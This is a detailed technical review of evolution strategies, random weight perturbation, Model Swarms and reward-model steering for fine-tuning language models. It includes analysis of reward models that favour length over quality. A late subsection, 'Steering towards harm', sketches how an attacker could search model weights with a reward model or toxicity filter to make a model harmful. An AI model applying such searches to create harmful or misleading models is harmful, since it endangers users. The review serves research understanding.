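On the two models that both Qiu's and Abdi's teams tested, the GRPO score differs far more between the papers than the ES score does. From one paper to the other, the GRPO score rises by 42 points on Qwen2.5-1.5B and 25 on Llama-3.2-1B, while the ES score rises by 16 on Qwen and falls by 2 on Llama. Much of the difference in results therefore comes from how well each team got GRPO to work. Abdi and colleagues used a different GRPO program, and they also mention settings and evaluation methods as possible causes. They report peak accuracy on validation questions, while Qiu and colleagues report accuracy on 2,000 separate test questions after a fixed amount of training.

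Prompt format may matter too. Abdi and colleagues found that wrapping the Countdown prompts in the Qwen chat format improved ES on Qwen2.5-1.5B. In the original experiment, that model solved only 0.7 per cent of puzzles before training. If each sampled answer has a 0.7 per cent chance of being right, a group of 30 answers to one prompt includes a correct one only 19 per cent of the time. Otherwise, every answer is wrong and GRPO can learn only from the small part of the reward that depends on format. ES compares whole models over many prompts, so it can still rank a model that solves two puzzles above one that solves none. A better prompt would remove part of this advantage.

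For Llama-3.2-3B, by contrast, GRPO scores almost the same in both papers, but ES scores 14 points lower in the later one. Qiu and colleagues ran 500 iterations while Hoy and colleagues ran 100, which probably explains some of the gap.

The studies also differ in how much computation they gave each method. Abdi and colleagues had both methods generate 6,000 answers per step, 30 for each of 200 prompts. Hoy and colleagues also used 6,000 for ES, but only about 500 for GRPO. Over a whole task, 100 iterations of ES produced 600,000 answers, roughly 15 times as many as GRPO. GRPO needs more computation per answer because it also requires gradients. Even so, Hoy and colleagues estimate that ES used 3.7 times as much computation as GRPO at 100 iterations and 11 times as much at 300. They report that both methods had levelled off, so a longer GRPO run might not have closed the gap. But their results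 don't show that ES is more efficient.

Some of the differences are also small enough to be chance. With 2,000 test questions and accuracy near 75 per cent, two equally good models tested on separate questions would typically differ by about 1.4 points, so the 0.6-point lead on Qwen3-4B after 100 iterations means little. Repeated runs can also change which method is ahead. In the single-task comparison, GRPO beat 100 iterations of ES on chemistry questions, 74.9 to 68.1. But when Hoy and colleagues trained models on several tasks in turn, with three random seeds, ES averaged 74.9 after the chemistry stage and GRPO averaged 64.5. GRPO's results varied by 7 points between seeds, while ES's varied by 1.

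ES can train all the weights of a language model with far smaller populations than earlier work suggested it would need. Whether it beats GRPO depends on the model, prompt, tuning and budget. Abdi and Hoy also found that ES moves the weights much further than GRPO does, which may harm the model's other skills.

None of these experiments used a learned reward model. Abdi and colleagues reused the original paper's Countdown reward, which gives 90 per cent of its weight to a correct answer and 10 per cent to the required format. For their other tasks, they compared answers with known solutions, as Hoy and colleagues did for all of theirs. Qiu and colleagues also trained a model to answer more briefly, but they measured length with a formula.

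A reward model gives nearly every answer a different score, so GRPO would rarely get a group of identical scores and could learn from nearly every prompt. ES might then lose one of its advantages over GRPO. ES would also need the reward model to score every answer, which means 600,000 answers in a run of the size just described.

### Noise with fewer dimensions

Adding separate noise to each weight requires one random number per weight for every altered model. Several methods use fewer random numbers. Before Qiu and colleagues, Jin and colleagues (2024) used CMA-ES to tune up to 1,600 numbers in low-rank adapters. CMA-ES keeps an estimate of how every pair of numbers should vary together. For 1,600 numbers, this is a table of 2.6 million entries, but for seven billion weights it would have about 5 × 10¹⁹, far too many to store.

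ESSA, by Korotyshova and colleagues (2025), starts from trained LoRA adapters and searches an even smaller space. Any matrix can be split into directions and their strengths, which are called singular values. ESSA fixes the directions and tunes only the strengths, so it can amplify or weaken changes that the adapter already makes but cannot introduce new directions. As in a swarm search among experts, earlier training determines what the search can reach.

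EGGROLL, which Sarkar and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, keeps all the weights adjustable but forms each noise matrix by multiplying two thin random matrices, as LoRA does to form its correction. At rank 1, a 4,096 × 4,096 noise matrix needs only 8,192 random numbers. One noise matrix can change the weights only in a very restricted way, but the update averages many of them. A weighted sum of 30 rank-1 matrices can have rank 30, and later steps add further directions. The final change therefore doesn't have to be low-rank, unlike one made by searching over a LoRA adapter.

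Hoy and colleagues credit both methods with making ES practical at larger scale.

### Random guessing around a trained model

If adding random noise to the weights so often helps, a search might not need repeated steps. Gan and Isola (2026) tested this in *Neural Thickets* with a method called RandOpt. It draws up to several thousand noise vectors, adds each to the original weights, and scores the resulting models on a small set of examples. It then keeps the best K models, usually 50, without combining their weights. For each new question, all K models answer, and RandOpt returns the most common answer. Gan and Isola compare the selection stage to best-of-n sampling in weight space.

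They define the density of good solutions as the probability that random noise improves a model's score by at least a margin m:

δ(m) = P[s(θ + ε) ≥ s(θ) + m]

Here s is the score on a task, and ε is noise with standard deviation σ. If δ(0.05) were 1 per cent, 1,000 draws would yield about ten models at least 5 points better than the original. Gan and Isola call a neighbourhood rich in such models a thicket. For Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 32 billion weights, the density rose steadily with size. RandOpt did not improve a version of GPT-2 with 0.1 billion weights. Its gains were small at 0.5 billion weights and rose sharply from about 1.5 billion. It also failed on models without pretraining, which suggests that the useful variation comes from pretraining and that the noise only exposes it.

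A small experiment by Gan and Isola supports this reading. They trained simple networks to continue curves, then added noise to the weights. In an untrained network, the noise had almost no effect on the shape of the predictions. A network trained on many kinds of curve produced varied continuations, some of which fitted a test line well. A network trained only on straight lines already predicted the line almost perfectly, so noise could not help.

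Their second claim is that the altered models are specialists. They ranked 500 altered models on each of seven tasks and calculated one minus the average correlation between the rankings. This value is 0 if the same models do best at everything and 1 if success on one task is unrelated to success on another. It rose with model size. Rankings dominated by chance would also give a value near 1, which weakens it as evidence of specialisation. If specialisation consistently came at the expense of other tasks, the correlations would be negative and the value would exceed 1.

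Chance also affects which models are selected. Suppose 5,000 equally good models each have an independent 50 per cent chance of answering each of 200 questions correctly. The top scorer will get about 63 per cent right by luck alone. Testing on separate questions reveals this luck, and voting reduces its effect. RandOpt performed much worse with one selected model than with 50.

With 50 votes, RandOpt matched or beat PPO, GRPO and ES in most comparisons with equal training computation, but the PPO and GRPO models answered only once. Voting over 50 answers raised PPO, GRPO and ES to about 79 per cent on Countdown with OLMo-3-7B, an open model, and the gap between methods shrank as training progressed. RandOpt also takes a lot of computation to use, because every question needs 50 answers. Gan and Isola reduced this computation by fine-tuning a single model on answers from the selected group.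 For Qwen2.5-1.5B on GSM8K, that model scored 74.9 per cent, compared with 76.4 for the group and 58.8 for the original model.

RandOpt can raise a model's score without improving its reasoning. For Qwen2.5-3B on GSM8K, 19.0 percentage points of the improvement came from questions that the original model had solved but answered in the wrong format. Another 12.3 points came from questions it had got wrong. Gan and Isola therefore suggest that there may be thickets of formats, styles and personalities as well as skills.

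### The same gains without changing the weights

In *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026), Dufour, Gardès and colleagues reproduced the gains but questioned the explanation. On Countdown, adding noise to all the weights of OLMo-3-7B raised accuracy from 66.6 to 90.8 per cent. Adding noise to any single component of the model's first block produced at least 85 per cent of this gain.

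Dufour and colleagues then left the weights unchanged and added noise to the model's output instead. At each step, a language model assigns every token in its vocabulary a number called a logit, and higher logits mean higher probabilities. They drew one random bias for each token and added these biases to the logits, making some tokens more likely and others less likely. Each set of biases stays the same for every prompt and position, so it can be scored and selected like an altered model. As in RandOpt, they kept the best 50 sets and combined the resulting answers by vote.

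The table below compares this method with others on OLMo-3-7B. Temperature sampling draws random answers from the original model and combines them by vote, without any selection. "Averaged weights" means a single model made by averaging the weights of altered models, instead of combining their answers by vote.

| Task | Original | Weight noise | Output biases | Temperature sampling | Averaged weights |
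|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 66.6 | 91.7 | 90.7 | 92.1 | 68.4 |
| GSM8K | 87.5 | 89.8 | 91.9 | 89.4 | 87.6 |
| MATH-500 | 63.3 | 80.7 | 81.3 | 77.7 | 62.0 |
| OlympiadBench | 38.0 | 48.3 | 52.5 | 49.8 | 36.5 |
| MBPP (programming) | 64.3 | 76.1 | 73.2 | 74.4 | 66.1 |
| ROCStories (stories) | 65.2 | 65.6 | 65.8 | 65.3 | 65.3 |
| USPTO (chemistry) | 28.6 | 42.6 | 42.7 | 36.3 | 31.9 |

The search over weight noise used 5,000 candidates, and the search over output biases used only 1,000. In a broader comparison with 5,000 candidates each, the two methods did not differ significantly on 22 of 28 combinations of model and task. Output biases did significantly better on three combinations, all involving reasoning tasks, and significantly worse on the remaining three, which involved other kinds of tasks.

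Much of this model's gain comes from voting alone, since temperature sampling scores nearly as well as the other methods on most tasks. Selection matters more when the original model is weak. On Countdown with Qwen2.5-1.5B, for example, temperature sampling reached at most 34.3 per cent, while weight noise with selection reached 37.4 per cent.

Selection can also favour a shortcut. On the chemistry task, the models made by adding noise to Qwen2.5-1.5B's weights voted for the most common reaction type on 76 per cent of questions. Their accuracy rose to 24.9 per cent, but always giving that answer would have scored 31.9 per cent.

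In the last column of the table, averaging the altered models into one gives almost no improvement. This doesn't necessarily mean that weight space lacks useful experts, because averaging also cancels most of the noise. The mean of 50 independent noise vectors is about a seventh as long as each of them, so the averaged model lies close to the original. ES also averages noise, but it weights the vectors by their scores and repeats the step hundreds of times.

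Dufour and colleagues explain their results with a linear approximation. If the noise is small, its effect on the logits is roughly proportional to its size, wherever in the network it enters:

new logits ≈ old logits + σ × J(x) × ε

J(x) contains the rate at which each logit changes with each weight, for the input x. At σ = 0.001, the linear approximation correctly predicted 89.7 per cent of the cases in which noise changed the model's top choice of token. This fell to 47.2 per cent at σ = 0.004 and 25.3 per cent at σ = 0.006. Gan and Isola measured density at σ = 0.005. They used different models, but the linear approximation is probably inaccurate for noise of that size.

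The formula also shows that the two kinds of noise differ. J(x) depends on the input, so a change to the weights shifts the logits differently for different prompts, while an output bias shifts them the same way for every prompt. The experiments show that most of the gains don't require this flexibility, but not that it is useless, and Dufour and colleagues say that useful structure may still exist near the original weights. Their language experiments also stop at seven billion weights, while density was still rising with size up to 32 billion.

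### Why simple changes can be enough

Research on trained adapters may help explain why random changes to the weights work. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, studied 18 language models with LoRA adapters. They split what each adapter adds to the model's internal state into a constant part and a part that varies with the input. The constant part alone kept an average of 85 per cent of the adapter's improvement on 17 reasoning and knowledge tasks.

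Gröger and colleagues then trained the constant part directly, as one fixed vector per layer. This gave an average accuracy of 74.6 per cent on the same tasks, compared with 74.5 for a rank-8 LoRA adapter and 62.0 for the original models. Since each vector is the same for every input, the original model must still distinguish one question from another. They conclude that the model already had the skill and only needed to be steered towards using it. They interpret the experts found with random noise in the same way, as states in which the model uses abilities it already has.

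By this account, random changes should succeed when the model already has the ability and a simple shift can bring it out, and should do worse when a task requires new information. Tests with arbitrary rules fit this prediction. When models had to learn a letter cipher or a made-up word table, the constant part of an adapter kept 74 per cent of the gain, the lowest share of any group. This evidence is indirect, because gradient training found these shifts and random guessing is a much weaker search method. Adapters can also improve a model without a constant shift. With the constant part removed, they still kept 61 per cent of their improvement on the reasoning and knowledge tasks.

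The evidence does not yet show that weight space itself holds the useful experts. Random weight changes do produce models that score higher, but many of the gains come from voting, better formatting or abilities that output biases can bring out equally well. This doubt does not apply to experts made by fine-tuning, because their weights contain the results of training on particular data. The output-bias experiments also do not explain the success of ES, which produces a single model that answers once. Qiu and colleagues used ES to raise Qwen2.5-3B's score on Countdown from 10.0 to 60.5 per cent without voting. A closer test would use ES to tune one model's output biases and another's weights, then compare the two models.

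This distinction matters for steering with a reward model because majority voting needs short answers that can match exactly, and two essays or pieces of advice almost never do. A search for better open-ended answers therefore has to either find a single model that is good on its own or use best-of-n sampling instead.

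## How far the search moves behaviour

Because Model Swarms returns a single model, it can handle open-ended requests. To test how far reward models can steer it on such requests, Feng and colleagues ran the search with three scorers: one for general quality, one that favours long answers and one that favours short ones. The last two test whether one pool of experts can yield models that behave in opposite ways.

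### The experiment and its scores

For each scorer, the search used 200 prompts from AlpacaFarm to find a model. Feng and colleagues then scored that model's answers to 550 test prompts, 400 from AlpacaFarm and 150 from Koala, another public collection of instructions.

The general scorer was InternLM2-7B-Reward, a public reward model that InternLM trained on 2.4 million preference pairs from people and AI systems. On RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model picks the better of two answers, it was right 98.6 per cent of the time on ordinary chat but 66.7 per cent on a harder set of chat questions.

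Feng and colleagues count 14 baselines: 12 ways of choosing or combining the ten experts, plus PPO and DPO. One of the 12, majority voting, does not work on open-ended answers, which leaves 13 to compare. The table gives the scores on the test prompts.

| Method | How it produces a model | General | Verbose | Concise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single expert | Picks the top-scoring expert | 0.562 | 0.642 | 0.490 |
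| Data merge | Trains one model on all ten data sets | 0.445 | 0.550 | 0.396 |
| Uniform averaging | Averages the weights of all ten experts | 0.612 | 0.572 | 0.540 |
| SLERP | Blends the top two experts along an arc | 0.316 | 0.611 | 0.204 |
| DARE-TIES | Thins out the experts' changes, settles clashes of sign, then merges | 0.403 | 0.604 | 0.315 |
| Model Stocks | Sets the blend from the geometry of the weights | 0.593 | 0.567 | 0.526 |
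| Greedy soup | Adds an expert to the average only if the score improves | 0.609 | 0.649 | 0.553 |
| Pack of LLMs | Favours experts that predict the prompt well | 0.609 | 0.641 | 0.529 |
| cBTM | Favours experts whose training data resemble the prompt | 0.559 | 0.591 | 0.463 |
| EvolMerge | Recombines the layers of the top two experts | 0.607 | 0.570 | 0.536 |
| LoraHub | Searches over mixing coefficients | 0.603 | 0.619 | 0.561 |
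| PPO | Trains on scored answers | 0.574 | 0.641 | 0.527 |
| DPO | Trains on preference pairs | 0.617 | 0.682 | 0.599 |
| Model Swarms | Moves experts towards the best points found | 0.621 | 0.770 | 0.639 |

The search improved general quality only slightly more than plain averaging did. It beat the best single expert by 0.059, but averaging all ten experts, which needs no search, already gave 0.050 of that gain. Model Swarms led averaging by 0.009 and DPO by 0.004, and these differences may be chance. If single scores have a standard deviation of 0.15, as in the earlier illustration, the difference between two averages over 550 prompts will typically vary by about 0.009. Feng and colleagues fairly describe Model Swarms as on par with PPO and DPO on general quality.

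The gains are in the two steered objectives. Model Swarms beat DPO, the runner-up, by 0.088 on the verbose scorer and by 0.040 on the concise one. Both leads are too large to be explained by the chance variation just described.

Feng and colleagues report improving controllability by up to 14.6 per cent. That figure fits the 200 validation prompts, where Model Swarms scored 0.780 for verbose responses and DPO scored 0.681. On the test prompts, Model Swarms leads by 12.9 per cent on the verbose score, 6.7 per cent on the concise score and 0.6 per cent on the general score. These leads average 6.7 per cent, which matches the average improvement the paper reports.

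PPO and DPO had only 200 prompts to train on, which Feng and colleagues note is just over three batches at a typical batch size of 64. They present this as the setting in which a search is useful, and for tasks that need labelled answers, 200 examples may well be all a developer has. But the shortage is artificial for a reward model, because it can score an answer to any prompt and public collections contain many thousands of prompts. The swarm also used its 200 prompts heavily, scoring up to 204,000 answers in one full-length run. The experiment therefore doesn't show how DPO would compare if it had ample data.

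### What the conflict consists of

The main text of the paper describes the verbose and concise scorers as two new reward models, which Feng and colleagues trained from the general one. The first is supposed to prefer longer and more comprehensive answers, the second shorter ones that get straight to the point. The appendix describes something simpler. Feng and colleagues ran Gemma-7B on the validation prompts and recorded how long its answers were. They then gave each answer under test a length percentile, according to where it fell in that record, and averaged the percentile with the general score:

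verbose = ½ × (g + L)

concise = ½ × (g + 1 − L)

Here g is the general score and L is the share of recorded answers shorter than the one being tested. For example, an answer with a general score of 0.60 that is longer than 80 per cent of the recorded answers gets 0.70 from the verbose scorer and 0.40 from the concise scorer.

The two accounts have different consequences, so the published scores can help to decide between them. Adding the two formulas cancels the length term:

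verbose + concise = g + ½

If the appendix is right, this must hold for the average scores of any single model, but it need not hold for two separately trained reward models.

Uniform averaging is a good test because it produces the same model for every scorer. Its verbose and concise scores, 0.572 and 0.540, add up to 1.112, which is also its general score plus 0.5. For the model trained on all ten data sets, the two totals are 0.946 and 0.945, and rounding explains the difference. On the validation prompts, the totals match to three decimal places for both models. The totals for SLERP, Model Stocks and EvolMerge also agree to within 0.001 on the test prompts, which suggests that each method produced nearly the same model for all three scorers. The appendix therefore almost certainly describes the scorers that Feng and colleagues used.

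The two preferences conflict only over length. Both include the general score, and an answer loses as much from one length term as it gains from the other. The formulas don't measure whether an answer is comprehensive or gets to the point. Padding raises L as much as useful detail does, and only the general score can penalise it.

SLERP shows how weak that penalty can be. Its general score of 0.316 is the lowest in the table and about half that of uniform averaging, yet its verbose score is higher, at 0.611 against 0.572. The formula implies that its answers had an average length percentile of 0.91, high enough to outweigh the low general score.

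Feng and colleagues observe that most baselines could satisfy one of the two preferences but not the other, and give SLERP as an example. The identity makes this unavoidable for any method that returns one fixed model. A fixed model with a general score of 0.6 has two preference scores that sum to 1.1, so they can't both be above 0.55. Uniform averaging and the data merge receive no information about which preference to serve. Only methods that produce a different model for each scorer, such as greedy soup, LoraHub, PPO and DPO, compete with Model Swarms at steering.

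The scale of the general score is also unclear. InternLM gives two examples of the reward model's raw output, 0.77 for a friendly reply and −2.22 for an unhelpful one. Averaging such numbers directly with a percentile between 0 and 1 would let the general score dominate. Feng and colleagues probably rescaled it first, but they do not describe how. The rescaling determines how much quality counts relative to length, and it also affects the percentages above. For example, adding 1 to every general score would leave every ranking and the gap of 0.088 unchanged, but it would cut the verbose lead over DPO from 12.9 to 7.4 per cent.

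### How much of the steering is length

Feng and colleagues do not report the lengths of the steered models' answers or their general scores. The figures that follow are estimates of both, calculated from the published scores using the formulas.

A verbose score of 0.770 means that the general score and the length percentile add up to 1.540. The percentile cannot exceed 1, so the general score was at least 0.540. The highest general score in the table is 0.621, which Model Swarms reached when it searched for general quality alone. If the verbose model's general score was no higher than that, its average length percentile was at least 0.92.

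On average, the verbose model's answers were longer than at least nine in ten of Gemma's, and the general score fell by at most 0.081.

For the concise model, the general score and the share of recorded answers longer than the model's add up to 1.278. If the general score was 0.621, that share was 0.66, and the model's answers had an average length percentile of 0.34. The limits are much wider here, because the model could also have written extremely short answers, with a percentile near 0 and a general score as low as 0.278. The published scores don't show whether the model became somewhat briefer and stayed as helpful, or became very terse and much less helpful.

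On both scorers, length accounts for nearly all of the gain over uniform averaging. On the verbose scorer, the sum of the general and length scores rose by 0.396, from 1.144 to 1.540. The general score contributed at most 0.009 of this, or about 2 per cent. On the concise scorer, the sum rose by 0.198, and the general score contributed at most 5 per cent. If steering lowered the general score, the length score rose by more than the total gain.

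We can use the same arithmetic to compare methods, assuming that each method's steered models kept the general score of its unsteered one:

| Method | Length percentile, verbose objective | Length percentile, concise objective |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform averaging | 53.2 | 53.2 |
| LoraHub | 63.5 | 48.1 |
| Greedy soup | 68.9 | 50.3 |
| PPO | 70.8 | 52.0 |
| DPO | 74.7 | 41.9 |
| Model Swarms | 91.9 | 34.3 |

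On this estimate, Model Swarms separated its two models by about 58 percentile points, DPO by 33 and LoraHub by 15. PPO hardly shortened its answers. LoraHub can reach almost the same blends as Model Swarms, so the models it could have tried must include some with very long or fairly short answers, but its search did not find them. One possible reason is that LoraHub can penalise large coefficients.

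Percentiles do not translate directly into words. If most of Gemma's answers had between 200 and 250 words, an average percentile of 0.92 might mean only a few dozen extra words. Feng and colleagues also capped answers at 10, 50, 100 or 512 tokens depending on the task, and open-ended instructions presumably had the highest cap. The verbose model may have often reached that cap, in which case some of its answers stopped mid-sentence and still got a high length score.

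### Why longer was easier than shorter

Compared with uniform averaging, the verbose search raised the average length percentile by at least 39 points. The concise search lowered it by at least 19 points, with no evidence in the scores of a larger drop.

One explanation is that the search started with a good verbose expert but no comparable concise one. The best single expert for the verbose scorer beat uniform averaging by 0.070, while the best for the concise scorer scored 0.050 below it.

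The general scorer could also have a verbosity bias, which would help the verbose search and hinder the concise one. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) traces this bias to the training data, because annotators may associate length with quality without noticing and the reward model then learns the association. Singhal (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, examined three settings in which reinforcement learning had raised reward-model scores and found that longer answers accounted for much of the increase. Rewarding length alone reproduced most of the improvement over supervised fine-tuning.

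Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) illustrate the bias in *RM-Bench* with three one-sentence explanations of Schrödinger's cat, the thought experiment about a cat that is both alive and dead. A reward model gave the correct sentence a score of 4.48. It gave 4.47 to the same sentence with "superposition" changed to "entanglement", which makes it wrong, and 4.66 to the wrong sentence with an extra clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics. They also tested nearly 40 reward models on pairs in which the wrong answer was longer or more heavily formatted. One of the strongest models picked the right answer only 46.6 per cent of the time, slightly below chance.

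If the general scorer in the swarm experiment favours long answers, length enters the verbose score twice, once through the percentile and once through g. In the concise score, the percentile rewards shorter answers while g rewards longer ones, so a search would stop shortening answers earlier. The test scores provide only limited evidence of such a bias. SLERP's answers were very long but had a poor general score, so length alone does not guarantee a high score, though SLERP may have damaged the model in other ways.

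A scorer with less length bias would give a cleaner test. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) fits a curve to the relation between an answer's length and the reward due to length alone. Earlier methods often assumed a straight line or no particular shape. The paper reports better benchmark results with both best-of-n and DPO. If g were such a scorer, the two halves of the verbose and concise formulas would overlap less in what they measure.

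### Comparison with simpler length controls

The swarm experiment has no baseline in which a model is simply asked for a short or detailed answer, although every model in it can take instructions. According to the formulas, for the uniformly averaged model, which requires no search, to match Model Swarms, a request for detail would have to raise its average length percentile from 0.53 to 0.93, and a request for brevity would have to lower it to 0.33, without changing its general score. Testing this would take only 1,100 answers, 550 for each request.

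The outcome is not obvious, because models often follow length instructions poorly. *LIFEBench* (May 2025) tested this across a range of tasks, languages and target lengths, and found models generally unreliable. They did worst on long targets and often fell well short of the output lengths their developers claimed. Task type, language and input length all affected the results. Newer models may do better, and a request for "a detailed answer" is easier to follow than one for exactly 2,000 words.

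Feng and colleagues discuss two mechanical controls but don't test them. One limits the number of tokens, which can cut an answer off before it is finished. The other makes the end-of-text token less likely, so the model keeps writing. They warn that this interferes with the model's probabilities and may harm the quality of the text. Both objections are reasonable. A model that tends to write briefly can plan a short answer and finish it, which a token limit cannot make it do.

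Weight-space search also has the practical advantage that its effect persists, so the steered model answers every prompt in the new style without an extra instruction. This is a disadvantage when the style doesn't suit the prompt. The length percentile appears to compare each answer with the same pool of recorded lengths for every prompt, so the verbose scorer rewards a long reply to a yes-or-no question as much as an equally long essay.

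Specialised training can control length much more precisely. *LARFT* (2026) trains models on 8,732 examples, each with a stated length between 10 and 4,000 words. Its evaluations on short and long targets score length and quality separately, and for short targets the length score measures how far each answer misses the requested length. The swarm experiment combines length and quality in one score and sets no target length. It shows that the search can make answers much longer or much shorter, but not that it can produce a requested length, such as 300 words.

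The verbose and concise formulas give length half of the total weight, and Feng and colleagues tried no other share. Searches using the same scorers with a tenth, a quarter and three-quarters of the weight on length would show whether behaviour changes smoothly as the objective changes, and how much general quality is lost at each step. Each setting would need its own search, which is a lot of computation for an adjustable control. Feng and colleagues suggest interpolating between the two finished models instead, with a number from 0 to 1 that the user controls, but they did not test this.

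Length is also unusually easy to steer. A program can measure it exactly, every answer has it, and the starting experts already differ in it. Tone, caution and political balance are harder to measure, and experts trained on code, reasoning and chat may hardly differ in them. That would limit a swarm search, which by the span argument can only exaggerate or combine differences its experts already have. The experiment provides no evidence on whether the method can steer these other preferences.

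Only the scorers evaluated the steered answers. Human annotators compared answers in another of the paper's experiments, on topics such as electric vehicles, but not those of the verbose and concise models. The scores don't show whether a reader would find the verbose model thorough or merely wordy.

### Steering towards harm

Feng and colleagues warn that, besides toxic language, a search could aim for the lowest reward-model scores or for particular social or political biases. They call for responsible use of the method and responsible release of the models it produces.

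Changing the sign of the utility function reverses the objective. The global best and global worst swap, so every particle moves towards the weights it would otherwise have moved away from. The concise scorer is a partial reversal, since it keeps the general score but reverses the sign of the length term. The search handled both versions without any change to the algorithm.

A conventional way to make a model harmful is to fine-tune it on harmful answers, which someone has to collect or write. An attacker who searches the weights instead needs only some prompts, a pool of openly available expert models and a scorer. A public reward model trained to recognise good answers can serve as the scorer. A filter that screens out toxic text can also rank models by how much of it they produce.

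Feng and colleagues did not search for harmful behaviour, so how far such a search would move a model remains unknown. Their search for safer behaviour raised the score on RealToxicityPrompts, a set of text openings that can lead models into toxic continuations, from 0.860 for the best single expert to 0.956. A harmful search might not move the score as far in the other direction, since the verbose and concise results differ in size even though the algorithm treated both alike. Ten adapters trained on ordinary instruction data may contain little harmful behaviour to amplify, but an attacker could add one that does.

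Harm can also come from an objective that looks harmless. Feng and colleagues suggest replacing the reward model with outcomes such as social media engagement, advertisement clicks or charity donations, and acknowledge that this has both positive and negative uses. A search for clicks would favour whatever weights produce them, even if those weights make the model misleading, unless the utility function also penalises that.

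## Adjusting between conflicting preferences

Model Swarms produced one model that writes long answers and another that writes shorter ones, but a user may want something in between. Other preferences also conflict. A summary can't be both complete and very brief, and an assistant that answers every request will sometimes give harmful advice. A developer can choose the trade-off first, write it into the utility function and search for a model that scores well on it. Or the developer can make one model per preference, then blend their weights in whatever proportion a user asks for.

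Blending takes much less computation than separate searches if users want many settings. A full-length swarm run involves scoring up to 204,000 answers, so searching separately for eleven settings, from 0 to 100 per cent in steps of ten, would mean scoring up to 2.2 million. Blending needs only two runs, one for each end of the range. However, a blend of two good models may be a poor compromise.

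### Fixing the trade-off before the search

The simplest way to combine two scores, s₁ and s₂, is a weighted sum:

f = w × s₁ + (1 − w) × s₂

With w = 0.7, a gain of 0.03 on the first score counts as much as a gain of 0.07 on the second. But some compromises never have the highest weighted sum, whatever the value of w. Suppose three models score (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.45, 0.45). All three are on the Pareto front, but for any w, one of the first two has a weighted sum of at least 0.5, while the third always has 0.45.

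The harmonic mean favours balance:

f = 2 × s₁ × s₂ / (s₁ + s₂)

| Scores | Average | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 and 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 0.75 and 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| 0.95 and 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.26 |

In the last row, a small gain on the weaker score raises the harmonic mean 40 times as much as an equal gain on the stronger one. The first two rows also show the scores that the verbose and concise scorers would give two models with a general score of 0.6. One model writes answers of median length, and the other writes answers longer than 90 per cent of the recorded ones. An equally weighted sum of the two scores ignores length because the length terms cancel, while the harmonic mean would steer the search towards answers of median length.

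The harmonic mean is better suited to test accuracy, which has a natural zero, than to reward-model scores. If one language model scores 0.3 and 0.9 on two reward models and another scores 0.5 and 0.6, their harmonic means are 0.45 and 0.55, so the second wins. If we add 2 to every score, the harmonic means become 2.57 and 2.55, and the first wins. Bradley–Terry training doesn't fix the zero point, so the choice between the two language models would depend on an arbitrary constant. A weighted sum doesn't have this problem, but it does depend on scale, so doubling one reward model's scores doubles its influence.

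A third rule, Tchebycheff scalarisation, depends only on the objective that is doing worst. It measures each reward from a reference point, multiplies the difference by the preference weight, and maximises the smallest result. Shifting a reward's zero has no effect if the reference point shifts with it. With equal weights and a reference point of (0, 0), the rule picks the model at (0.45, 0.45) in the earlier example. *Multi-Objective Large Language Model Alignment with Hierarchical Experts* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2026) uses the rule to train part of a system described below. In its experiments, reinforcement learning on weighted sums often drifted towards the ends of the Pareto front and became unstable, while training with the Tchebycheff rule stayed stable and covered the whole front.

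Feng and colleagues used the harmonic mean in the swarm search, with two tasks in each of four domains. The table gives accuracy on the test questions. The strongest baseline is the best of eleven methods on each task, and it differs from row to row.

| Domain | Task | Best single expert | Strongest baseline | Model Swarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | MedQA | 0.423 | 0.427 | 0.443 |
| Medicine | MedMCQA | 0.432 | 0.439 | 0.457 |
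| Law | Hearsay | 0.638 | 0.638 | 0.702 |
| Law | Citation prediction | 0.500 | 0.545 | 0.602 |
| Science | SciFact | 0.545 | 0.729 | 0.743 |
| Science | STEM questions | 0.171 | 0.171 | 0.188 |
| Culture | Norms by country | 0.544 | 0.544 | 0.559 |
| Culture | Norms by value | 0.585 | 0.587 | 0.603 |

The search led on all eight tasks, by 5.7 per cent on average. Its largest leads were on the two legal tasks, but one of these, hearsay, probably has a small test set. Seven of the twelve published hearsay scores are exact multiples of 1/94, which suggests 94 questions. If so, the search led by six questions, which could easily be chance.

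These results provide little evidence about preferences where satisfying one means sacrificing the other, because the two tasks in each pair help each other. Feng and colleagues also searched for weights with a high harmonic mean of scores on MMLU and NLGraph, then tested the resulting model on Knowledge Crosswords, which requires both factual knowledge and reasoning about networks. They report that the benefits of the joint search carried over to this third task.

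### Blending after training

Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, proposed the second approach. They start from one fine-tuned model and train a separate copy for each reward model. They then average the copies' weights:

θ = λ₁θ₁ + λ₂θ₂ + … + λ_Nθ_N

The coefficients λ are at least 0 and add up to 1, so with two experts, a single number between 0 and 1 sets the blend. A user who wants the first preference to count for 70 per cent can set λ₁ to 0.7, or try several values on sample prompts and keep the one that gives the best answers.

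A rewarded soup blends experts trained by reinforcement learning on reward models, with coefficients set according to the user's preference. Model Swarms also blends experts, but it starts with experts trained on general instruction data and uses the reward model to find the coefficients.

The method relies on linear mode connectivity. Without it, the network halfway between two working networks may not work at all. For this property to hold, Rame and colleagues require a blend to score at least as well on every reward as the matching average of the experts' scores. If one expert scores 0.8 on a reward and the other 0.4, the halfway blend must score at least 0.6. The property tends to hold for models fine-tuned from the same starting point, because their weights stay close together, and to fail for models trained from scratch. Hoy and colleagues report a connecting path of this kind even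 between a model trained with ES and one trained with GRPO.

For the language experiments, Rame and colleagues used PPO to train LoRA adapters for LLaMA-7B, an open model from Meta. The tasks included news summaries, Reddit summaries, answers to technical questions and film reviews. In the summary tasks, one reward model scored completeness and the other scored factual accuracy. The blends scored above the straight line between the two experts and close to the model trained directly on the average of both rewards.

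Researchers often compare whole fronts by their hypervolume. With two rewards, this is the area, measured from a fixed corner, of all the points that at least one model on the front matches or beats on both rewards. With the corner at (0, 0), the earlier front of (0.8, 0.3), (0.6, 0.6) and (0.3, 0.8) has a hypervolume of 0.48, which would fall to 0.39 without the middle model.

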